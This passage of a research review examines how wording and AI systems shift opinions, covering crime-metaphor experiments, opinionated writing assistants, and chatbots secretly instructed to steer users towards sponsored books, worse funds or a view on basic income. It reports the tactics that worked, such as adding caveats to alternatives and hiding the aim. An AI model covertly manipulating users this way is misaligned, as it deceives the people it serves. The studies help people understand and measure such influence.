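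A second version changed only one word in the opening sentence, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was almost as large. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then tested whether the words had merely made people think of hunting or medicine. They had participants give a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, and which word they were given made no difference. The metaphor affected which issue people chose to investigate when it came in the first sentence of the report, but not when it came in the last. They suggest that an early metaphor shapes how people understand later phrases, such as the city's weakened "defense systems".

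Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked readers to mark the part of the report that had influenced them most. Only 3% to 15% picked the metaphor, depending on the experiment. Most picked the crime statistics, which were the same for everyone. These percentages measure what readers believed had influenced them, not whether they noticed the metaphor, since a reader could notice it and still think that 500 murders mattered more.

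In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) used a different test. People chose the best policy from a list and, in two of the three experiments, then tried to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a ___ ravaging the city of Addison". Slightly under half remembered it. The metaphor influenced those who had forgotten it as much as those who remembered it. This is better evidence that the influence can go unrecognised, although someone who cannot recall a word after a few minutes may still have noticed it while reading.

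Across five experiments, the metaphors influenced Democrats and independents but had no consistent effect on Republicans, who already favoured enforcement more. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suspect that Republicans had firmer views on crime. They point to a 2010 study by David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber in which a carbon charge gained much more Republican support when it was called an "offset" than when it was called a "tax", while Democrats supported it under either name. If firm views do weaken the effect of wording, calling the traffic charge a contribution would do little to change the minds of its firm opponents or supporters.

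### The failed replication and the reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the earlier experiments compared two metaphors with each other but never with plain language. They added a version that began "Crime is a problem". They also wrote a version of the report without its other figurative phrases, such as "succumbed to crime", in case those were reinforcing the opening metaphor.

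None of the four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, found an effect of the metaphor. The largest had 1,026 people. Adding the control did not cause this result, since "beast" and "virus" readers did not differ from each other either. Removing the supporting phrases made no difference to people's preferences.

The report itself did seem to change people's views. In the first two experiments, participants ranked the policies before and after reading, and their preference for enforcement rose by about 0.4 SD in one and 0.5 SD in the other, whichever version they had read. Some of that rise may have come from asking the same question twice, because participants may have thought they were supposed to change their answers, and no group answered twice without reading a report. Even so, learning that crime was rising probably influenced these readers more than what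 the report called it.

In reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) argued that the null result came from an outdated classification. One of the five policies was to develop neighbourhood watch programmes and do more community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement because a small group had rated it slightly nearer to enforcement than to reform in 2011. By 2014, a new group rated it clearly nearer to reform.

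Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one. Under the old classification, the virus metaphor appeared to make people *more* favourable to enforcement. Under the new one, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers chose enforcement, a small effect in the predicted direction.

The earlier result was fragile because it reversed when one policy, neighbourhood watch, changed category. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran a further test that offered only street patrols and education reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of "beast" readers and 53.4% of "virus" readers. If the metaphor had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in 25.

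The table shows the share of people who favoured enforcement in each of these experiments. The 2014 row gives results from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, counting people's first choices under their original classification. Among people given that experiment's plain "problem" version, 56% favoured enforcement.

| Year | What people did | People | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Proposed a solution (several metaphorical words) | 455 | 74% | 56% |
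| 2011 | Proposed a solution (one word) | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011 | Chose what to investigate (word in first sentence) | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2011 | Chose what to investigate (word in last sentence) | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| 2013 | Chose the best policy from a list (three experiments) | 939 | 42% | 31% |
| 2014 | Ranked five policies | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015 | Chose between two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

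The gap fell from about 18 percentage points to 11 and then to 8 or fewer. Opinions about crime may have changed in the meantime, and a metaphor may have more influence when people write an answer from scratch than when they choose from a list. First published estimates of an effect are also often too high. On this evidence, swapping "beast" for "virus" probably changes some people's preferences, producing a gap of about 5 to 8 percentage points.

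Thibodeau and Boroditsky also object to treating "problem" as neutral. People rated "Crime is a problem" as much milder than either metaphor, scoring its severity at 58 out of 100, compared with 80 for "beast" and 78 for "virus". They are right that severity, rather than metaphor, could explain a difference from "problem". But their objection cannot explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference between "beast" and "virus".

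### Metaphors beyond crime

One city and two metaphors provide limited evidence, so results averaged over many topics are useful. Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard's *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002) found that metaphorical messages changed attitudes more than literal ones, with an average correlation (r) of 0.07. That is a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations, since the difference is roughly twice r when effects are small. A later analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found an r of 0.09.

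Sopory and Dillard's figure rose to 0.42 when a message used a single new metaphor, early, for a familiar subject. That would be a large effect, but it comes from the most favourable combination of conditions, and such results often shrink in later tests. The advantage of an early metaphor does at least fit the results from Addison.

In 2019 Britta Brugman, Christian Burgers (one of the three researchers behind the failed replication) and Barbara Vis combined 91 experiments on political metaphors, with 34,783 participants. Overall, metaphorical versions were more persuasive than non-metaphorical ones by 0.11 SD. The average hides a large difference between two kinds of experiment:

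- In 55 experiments, the researchers changed metaphorical words, for example by describing politics as a battle. The effect was 0.04 SD.
- In 36 experiments, the whole text took a metaphorical view of its subject, for example by covering an election as a contest of tactics. The effect was 0.22 SD.

An article about candidates' tactics differs in content from one about their policies, so the larger figure includes the effect of that difference. The better estimate for wording alone is 0.04 SD. At that size, the average reader of the metaphorical version would be more persuaded than about 52% of those who read the plain one.

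Even the 0.04 SD figure needs careful interpretation. The analysis left out the 2011 crime experiments because they had no plain version, but included all four experiments that found no effect. It also averaged over good and bad metaphors. Metaphorical words had a larger effect on beliefs, such as who is to blame for a problem (0.27 SD), than on attitudes, such as support for a policy (0.03 SD). A notice describing the centre as "choking" might therefore convince residents that traffic is dangerous without making them want to pay £6 a day. However, experiments published in journals tended to show larger effects than those in dissertations and conference papers, so the true averages could be even lower.

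### Stating the conclusion or leaving it out

In a 1997 meta-analysis of experiments, O'Keefe found that messages were more persuasive when they stated their conclusion than when the same messages left it out. This is the opposite of what Lombardi Vallauri's argument that people trust conclusions that feel like their own would suggest, which is that a notice should persuade more residents if it lets them work out for themselves that the charge is a good idea than if it tells them so. O'Keefe also found little support for the common advice to leave the conclusion out when the audience is intelligent or hostile.

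The most likely reason is that many readers miss the hint. When Mazzarella and colleagues had a character only hint that a projector was gone, most participants did not think he meant that. A hint might lower resistance among readers who understand it but still persuade less on average than a direct statement, because so many readers don't understand it.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that indirect messages generally work better, but they do not test concealment. Both versions were usually open attempts to persuade, so even readers who were given no conclusion knew that someone wanted to change their minds. A council that hides its aim might avoid some of the resistance that both versions met. It might also choose to hint even if hinting persuades fewer people, because it could more easily deny that it meant what it hinted.

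O'Keefe later helped to review 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies, of choices that persuaders face, such as whether to state the conclusion, use a metaphor, tell a story or add humour. The typical average difference between the two options was about 0.2 standard deviations (an r of about 0.10), and results varied so much that the option that was usually better could easily do worse in the next case. Both versions of a message may still persuade well, since these figures measure only the difference between them. But a firm could not simply look up the most effective wording for its notices. It would have to test several versions on its own readers, which a company with a popular chatbot can do cheaply.

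### When readers meet both sides

Most framing experiments show each person one version, but residents may also hear from the charge's opponents. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault argued in 2004 that hearing opposing frames makes a great difference. They asked people whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally, and 85% said yes when the question began "Given the importance of free speech", compared with 45% when it began "Given the risk of violence".

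That 40-point gap is far larger than any in the metaphor studies, but the openings differed in more than wording, because each gave people a different reason to think about. Political scientists call this emphasis framing. In equivalence framing, the two versions say the same thing, as "200 saved" and "400 die" do on the usual reading. Emphasis framing is closer to leaving out the outer districts than to writing "relief".

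Sniderman and Theriault found that people who heard both reasons relied more on their own values and chose the side that fitted them. In 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that the effect also depends on how strong the arguments are. They asked some people to rate the strength of arguments about a plan to limit urban growth and about a rally by a hate group, then gave others different combinations of those arguments. Two strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out. A strong argument had more influence than a weak one even when people met the weak one more often, and a weak argument could backfire when it was opposed by a strong one.

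Competing wording also weakens the effect of wording alone. In 2004, Druckman used problems like the one about the disease and found that the effect largely disappeared when people also saw the opposite wording or discussed the problem with others who had seen it.

However, opposing messages may not cancel out when people see them at different times. In experiments that Chong and Druckman published in 2010, people saw opposing messages days or weeks apart. The effect of the earlier message had often faded by then, and the later one tended to have more influence. If the council's notice arrives the week before a vote, it may therefore sway residents more than the case its opponents made a month earlier. And a resident who asks a chatbot about the charge may hear only one side when she makes up her mind.

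### Framing written by AI

There is little direct evidence on how people respond to AI-written texts that give the same facts in different words. Shu and colleagues came close to testing this when they had GPT-4o retell historical protests with a liberal framing, which moved readers' opinions slightly, but the accounts could differ in which details they included as well as in wording. Röttger and colleagues' experiments with AI-assisted paragraphs have the same problem.

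Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) tested how metaphors affect the models themselves. In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, they trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on harmful medical advice and then asked it questions about security. When they hid the metaphors in the advice before training, 28.8% of the model's answers were seriously harmful, compared with 47.1% when they hid the same amount of text at random. Metaphors seem to help a model apply what it has learned about one subject to another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the crime metaphors, where "beast" draws a model towards punishment and "virus" towards prevention.

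An officer who tells a model that the centre is "choking" might therefore get back a draft that treats the charge as urgent. But the experiment did not involve readers, so it did not test whether such a draft would change residents' minds. For now, the evidence on human wording is the best guide to the effects of AI wording, since readers see only the words. It could be a poor guide if a model can try thousands of phrasings and keep the most effective one, because the averages come from phrasings that researchers chose without such a search.

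### How large the effect is

Replacing plain words with loaded or metaphorical ones probably moves the average reader's opinion of a policy by between zero and 0.2 standard deviations (SD). The estimate for metaphorical words alone is near the bottom of that range. If residents were evenly split on the charge, a shift of 0.04 SD would change support by about 2 percentage points, and a shift of 0.15 SD by about 6. Most experiments measured opinions within minutes, so the effect on a vote weeks later is likely to be smaller.

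Wording has larger effects when readers have little else to go on. This happens when they cannot judge the quantity for themselves, the options are about equally good, they have no firm view, or they have not heard the other side. A new resident who has never driven into the centre meets several of these conditions, while a driver from the outer districts who already pays for parking meets almost none.

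A text can sway people much more by changing which considerations it raises than by changing how it words them, as the question about the rally shows. If the council wanted as much support as possible without saying anything false, leaving out the £1,400 a year would probably help more than calling the charge a "contribution".

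## Do opinions shift unnoticed when AI helps write or advise?

A resident who reads the council's notice can treat it as someone else's text. If she uses a slanted assistant to write to the council, she helps produce the one-sided text herself, and if she asks a slanted chatbot for advice, she may mistake its account for impartial help. Researchers have tested both situations by secretly biasing a model and letting people use it. Most of these experiments show whether opinions or choices changed and give some idea of how many people noticed the bias. Fewer show whether hiding the aim made the influence stronger or weaker, because that requires a second group who are exposed to the same influence but told its aim.

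### A writing assistant with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the first such experiment on a public issue. On an imitation of Reddit, they had 1,506 Americans reply to a post asking whether social media is good for society. Each reply had to be at least five sentences long.

A control group of 507 people wrote without help. The others used an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Whenever they paused, it suggested a continuation in grey, which they could accept word by word or ignore. The researchers' software added a hidden instruction to each person's text before sending it to the model. The instruction was to explain why social media is good in the group of 508 people and why it is bad in the group of 491. The model's suggestions still tended to match the writer's view when the writer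 argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. After that, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the assigned view.

Independent judges labelled every sentence in the posts. Compared with the control group, posts in each assisted group leaned about 0.5 SD further towards the assistant's side. This is not surprising, since the model wrote some of the text. More importantly, in a survey that participants answered for themselves afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Survey opinions shifted by 0.22 SD towards the favourable assistant's view and by 0.19 SD towards the critical one's. Both shifts are near the top of the range for changes in wording alone, although this assistant could also suggest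 new arguments.

Few people noticed that the assistant favored one side. When it took the writer's own side, only 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". When it took the other side, 30% disagreed, but more than half still agreed. Between 20% and 34% said that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Many of the rest may have been right that it had not, since changes among a minority could account for the average shift.

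Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence *latent persuasion*. A model that produces some views more often than others affects what its users write and think, even though nobody has composed a message to persuade them. The researchers compare this to a nudge, because the assistant makes one view easier to express than another. The term covers both accidental leans, such as those in ordinary AI edits, and secret instructions. Their experiment tested concealed influence, because the researchers had hidden an aim.

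### Were the writers just in a hurry?

Participants earned $1.50 for a task of about six minutes, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. But they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the suggestions. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions.

The assistant shifted the posts more when people wrote quickly. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (good), the shift was 0.38 for people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time for five sentences. Time pressure therefore explains only part of the effect. But participants chose their own pace, so the slower writers may have differed from the faster ones in other ways. The later survey is better evidence that time pressure isn't the whole explanation, because agreeing with the assistant there didn't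 save any time.

The reason opinions moved is less clear. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments fully explain the shift, because the posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence instead of moving towards it gradually. But the posts would show the same pattern if people accepted a suggestion in their first sentence and its arguments convinced them only later. Another possible explanation is self-perception theory, which holds that people without a firm view infer their opinion from what they have just done. A resident who has written three sentences in favour of the traffic charge may conclude that she must support it.

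The figures for noticing are also approximate, because the researchers did not ask for participants' opinions before the task, to avoid making them commit to a view. They asked afterwards what participants had thought beforehand, and the assistant had shifted those recollections by 0.14 SD, so some writers whom the researchers counted as sharing the assistant's view may have started out with the opposite one.

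### More issues, and two kinds of warning

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several members of the first team, extended the work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote about standardised tests in schools, the death penalty, voting by people with serious criminal convictions, genetically modified crops and fracking. Their attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of its bias or its influence on them.

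Some participants saw similar arguments as a fixed text instead of as suggestions while they typed. The fixed text influenced them less than the assistant influenced its users. This supports the idea that the assistant's effect comes partly from its involvement in the writing, not only from the information it supplies.

The researchers also warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in attitudes, which suggests that the assistant's influence did not depend only on people being unaware of its bias. A warning does not supply the arguments that the assistant leaves out. A resident who learns that her assistant favours traffic charges still has to think of the outer districts herself, and if she learns it only afterwards, she has already built her letter on the assistant's points.

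### How a suggestion enters the writer's thinking

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between the suggestion and the finished text. They had 19 people write about social media with a similar opinionated assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session on screen. They also analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions.

In the standard psychological account, writers search their memory for ideas, put them into words and then judge the result. The assistant disrupted this order by showing suggestions about two seconds after a writer paused, often before she knew what she wanted to say. Writers then spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether they agreed. Bhat and colleagues call this *reactive writing*.

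A suggested sentence is more likely to be something a writer agrees with than the point that matters most to her. Suppose a resident writing a letter pauses to think about the outer districts, and the assistant suggests a sentence about cleaner air. She agrees that cleaner air is good, so she accepts the sentence and adds another about her children. She believes every word, but her letter may now leave out the point she was about to make.

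The session records fit this account. When a writer saw suggestions on a topic, that topic was much more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The writer's own choice of topic may explain some of this association, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had already begun. Still, writers seem to have adopted suggested ideas and expressed them in their own words, which a search for copied text would miss.

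The interviewed writers did not notice this influence. They felt in full control because they could always edit the final text, but a writer who can delete a sentence may still not know where the idea for it came from.

People can also adopt a model's reasons on subjects they know well. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect from data. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the specialists worked with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists did not know this, and the agent made the best honest case it could for the selected option.

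They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those four leans were also enough to predict 82% of their final recommendations about whether to extend or end a programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

When the specialists later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. This doesn't prove that the agent changed their minds. When both options are defensible, a busy analyst loses little by going along with either, and she may leave out the agent because she thinks a justification should give reasons rather than sources. But anyone who later read her account couldn't tell that a coin flip lay behind it.

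### Advisers with a hidden aim

Chatbots that give advice can influence people more than writing assistants can, because people ask them what to do. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, a study led from Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. Each participant considered three imaginary decisions, either about money (such as which fitness tracker to buy) or about emotions (such as how to handle a fight with a close friend). Each decision had one best option and three worse ones, and participants rated all four before and after talking to one of three AI advisers.

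The first adviser tried to help. The second secretly aimed to steer people towards a particular worse option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), this adviser's instructions assigned 100 points to that option, 50 to either of the other bad ones and none to the best. The third had the same aim and was also given psychological tactics, including charm, guilt and urgency.

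| Participants who... | Helpful adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a worse option (money, share of decisions) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a worse option (emotions, share of decisions) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Called the adviser helpful (money) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the adviser helpful (emotions) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned a possible ulterior motive (money) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
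| Mentioned a possible ulterior motive (emotions) | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The first figure in the table is uncertain, because the abstract of the 2025 version gives 35.8% instead of 28.3%. The difference between advisers is large with either figure.

In the version published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in September 2026, the hidden aims made the odds of preferring a worse option five to eight times as high. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* wrongly reported this as people choosing badly "five to eight times more often". If 35% of people would choose badly with a good adviser and 73% with a bad one, the odds rise fivefold (from 0.54 to 2.7), but the number of bad choices only doubles.

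The study also compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap comes from the helpful adviser moving many people to the best option. Participants had nothing at stake and talked for at least ten turns with an adviser that knew their personality profile. They also could not look up reviews, because the products were invented, so a real shopper might be harder to mislead.

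The researchers did not ask participants whether they suspected a hidden motive, so the figures in the last two rows include only people who brought it up themselves. Others may have had suspicions without mentioning them, even if they rated the adviser as very helpful.

The tactics made no clear difference to how many people switched to a worse option, but they seem to have made people more suspicious in the decisions about money. The share who were suspicious rose from 13.2% to 28.9%, a difference of roughly six people with only about 39 in each group. This is weak evidence that obvious tactics can make people suspect an adviser without making it more persuasive.

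*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample and more ordinary questions. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for advice on subjects such as loneliness, investing and online privacy. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user rely on it emotionally or spend more. In others it had a benign one, such as encouraging independence or pointing out cheaper options. In the rest it had no hidden aim. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

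Beliefs moved by 3.3 points on average. Individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points and a median close to zero. This suggests that when people ask everyday questions, a small average change can result from a few large ones. The average includes conversations with no hidden aim and others in which the model may have been pushing the opposite way, so it doesn't estimate how much a harmful aim can change beliefs.

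Shen and colleagues then applied several existing automated tests for manipulation and deception to the conversations. The scores had almost no relationship to how far people's beliefs had moved. Only a rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall correlated reliably with belief change, and that correlation was weak (0.14). How manipulative a model's language looks may therefore be a poor guide to whether it changes anyone's mind.

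### A bookseller with a secret

None of these advisers disclosed its aim to a comparison group, so their results cannot show what concealment contributed. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment that included this comparison. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored but did not tell most participants.

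Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models. The last column of the table gives a detection score. If a participant reported that the system had favoured some books, their score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who reported no favouritism scored zero.

| Group | How the system treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
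|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Put them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | Did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | Tried to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

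People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot was told to persuade. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

Only 22.3% of people in the persuasion group and 14.6% in the concealed group reported any bias. Most of those who noticed something could also say which books the chatbot had favoured. But these figures may understate how much people knew. Participants in the labelled group received a warning and saw labels throughout, yet their detection score was only 35.1%. Some probably saw that a book was sponsored but did not think of this as bias in the chatbot, and people in the other groups may have interpreted the question the same way.

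### What concealment added and what it cost

The persuasion group was already under a form of concealed influence, because nobody had told them about the sponsors. Comparing them with the labelled group shows how much this secrecy helped the chatbot persuade people. The difference was 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Telling the model to hide its persuasion had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, lowering the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 20.5 points. Concealed persuasion kept about 40% of the advantage that unrestricted persuasion had over just showing the sponsored books first. The camera firm might therefore lose little influence by admitting its interest in traffic charges, but it could lose over half by making its software sound impartial.

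The labelled and concealed groups took part in a second experiment about two weeks after the others, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between the groups in these two comparisons. They recruited everyone in the same way, and the timing is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 20.5 points, but the 5.7-point difference is less certain.

A financial experiment also found that disclosure did little. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same share index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the proportion who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their answer made no difference.

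This, together with the failed warnings about writing assistants, suggests that the influence does not depend much on people not knowing its aim. A buyer who knows that a book is sponsored still does not know what the chatbot would have said about the other books if there had been no sponsor. Disclosure may matter more in politics, where people seem to resist a chatbot they think is biased.

### Playing down the alternatives

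Salvi and colleagues examined the conversations to see how the chatbots persuaded people. The models praised nearly every sponsored book and often tailored the description to the reader, but they rarely made things up. They attached caveats and warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

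The two ways of playing down the alternatives were most strongly linked to people choosing a sponsored book. Praise was not clearly linked to it, probably because the models used praise almost every time. Readers expect a seller to praise its products and can allow for that. But they may take a warning that a novel "starts slowly" as a sign of honesty, and they are unlikely to ask why a book got one sentence instead of five. This is selective emphasis again, spread across several descriptions, so someone who read only one would not see it.

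When the models had to hide their aim, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and tailoring fell by about half. The gap in caveats shrank less, from 55 points to 38. In a statistical analysis, the differences in tactics and language accounted for more than 90% of the 20.5 points by which concealment reduced persuasion. Concealed persuasion seems to have worked less well mainly because the models did less persuading. But the researchers did not assign the tactics at random, so a model may have used more of them with people who were already easier to persuade.

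### How people reacted to the truth

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had merely given in should have been more likely to take the money. The evidence is weak, because around two thirds of participants preferred the dollar whichever system they had used. The sponsored books were also chosen at random from the closest matches to each request, so a person the chatbot steered towards one may have lost very little.

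The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book barely changed in the search group, but it fell by 3.2 points in the placement-only chat group and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most people kept their choice even after learning that a chatbot had tried to influence it.

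The fall was just as large in the labelled group, whose members had known from the start which books the chatbot was sponsored to promote. They may not have realised until the debriefing that its lukewarm remarks about the other books were part of the promotion.

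## Does covert influence work in everyday use?

In the experiments with writing assistants and booksellers, the model's hidden aim concerned a subject people were already discussing. A company that wants to change opinions about a policy can't count on its users discussing that policy. They mostly want help with work, school or shopping, so either a user has to bring up the policy or the model has to raise it unasked.

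Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested covert persuasion under these conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot with web search and voice, much like the commercial ones, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to find people willing to use it. For four weeks they paid participants to try it on tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. They then divided 3,160 people at random into three groups for eight weeks:

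- 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to persuade them.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary version.
- 632 people also used the ordinary version, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The hidden instruction was for the model to argue against whatever the participant already thought about UBI, or to take a random side if the participant was neutral. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or similar matters, the model was to add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came up, it was not to mention UBI. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

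The researchers chose universal basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday topics lead to it. AI companies also have some interest in the policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that studies it as a response to job losses from AI.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
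| Change in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the sentences naming UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The covert effect plausibly lies between zero and 0.069 SD, so there may be no effect, and a large one is very unlikely. Seven weekly surveys during the study showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was building up.

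The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because participants gave their views on UBI straight after it, whereas a covert mention might have been weeks old by the final survey. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to see how long each effect lasted, but they dropped it because the covert effect was so small. We don't know how much of the 0.36 SD would have lasted.

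### Few openings

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see the chatbot mention UBI. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then put an economics story at the top of every user's daily news digest and added suggested questions about the economy to the home page. They did this for all three groups, so the groups still differed only in the instruction. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention UBI at least once. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

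The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, partly because people seldom discussed anything related to it. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. A company with views on immigration or abortion would have had even fewer chances to raise them, since those topics appeared in 0.3% and 0.04% of conversations.

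The covert version of the model also raised UBI in only 11% of the conversations where a classifier predicted that the user's messages could lead to it. A bolder instruction would have made the model bring it up more often, but users soon notice when a chatbot keeps returning to one subject, as they did when Grok kept bringing up South Africa.

Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with commercial chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in 5.75% of them, but only 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. In about one in 10,000, the user asked whom or what to vote for. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower category of political requests, which made up about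 half a percent of US conversations in its data from April and May. Only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation.

### Weak messages

The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the covert group, including people who never heard about UBI from the chatbot. To estimate the effect on those it reached, the researchers divided this average by the difference the instruction made to the share of people reached:

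effect on people reached = 0.034 SD ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The 0.51 means that, among participants who completed the final survey, the instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. This is lower than the 60% who saw any mention of UBI, because some mentions did not take the assigned side. For example, arguments against UBI often began by acknowledging its benefits.

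The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that the instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. If the instruction also changed how the model described taxes or welfare in other conversations, some of the 0.034 SD came from those, and 0.07 is too high. The second is that the instruction did not stop anyone from having a conversation in which the chatbot argued its side. That is easier to accept, since fewer than 1% of people using the ordinary version had one. Even if both assumptions hold, the estimate applies to people who talk to a chatbot about subjects related to UBI, who may not be typical.

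If a covert mention had been as persuasive as the open conversation, reaching about half the group would have produced an average shift of 0.36 × 0.51, or 0.18 SD. The actual shift was about a fifth of that. So the shortage of openings for a covert mention roughly halved the effect, and whatever made the messages weaker reduced it by a further factor of five.

The effect may be weak partly because it fades. Among people who had an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. But people ended up in this group through their own use of the chatbot, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The messages' short length probably matters too. A couple of sentences in an answer about something else can't present much evidence, and evidence seems to be what makes long conversations persuasive.

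To test whether more exposure had more effect, the researchers replayed each participant's conversations from the first four weeks and predicted how often the covert version of the chatbot would have a chance to argue its side. The third of participants with the most predicted chances went on to have an average of 1.87 conversations in which it did so, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. Their opinions shifted no further, but the effect on the whole group was barely detectable, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the thirds.

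A smaller test on the same platform suggests that covert instructions can work when the subject does come up. Before the main experiment, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to stress the mental health benefits of social media to some participants without volunteering the harms, and to give the others a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it. Those who got the one-sided version were 0.17 SD more favourable to social media afterwards than the others. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and no longer detectable after nine weeks.

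The researchers had not registered this test in advance, but it matches the camera firm's software more closely. A council officer who asks for a notice about the traffic charge has already chosen the subject, so the firm does not need its model to bring up the charge in conversations about holidays.

### What users noticed

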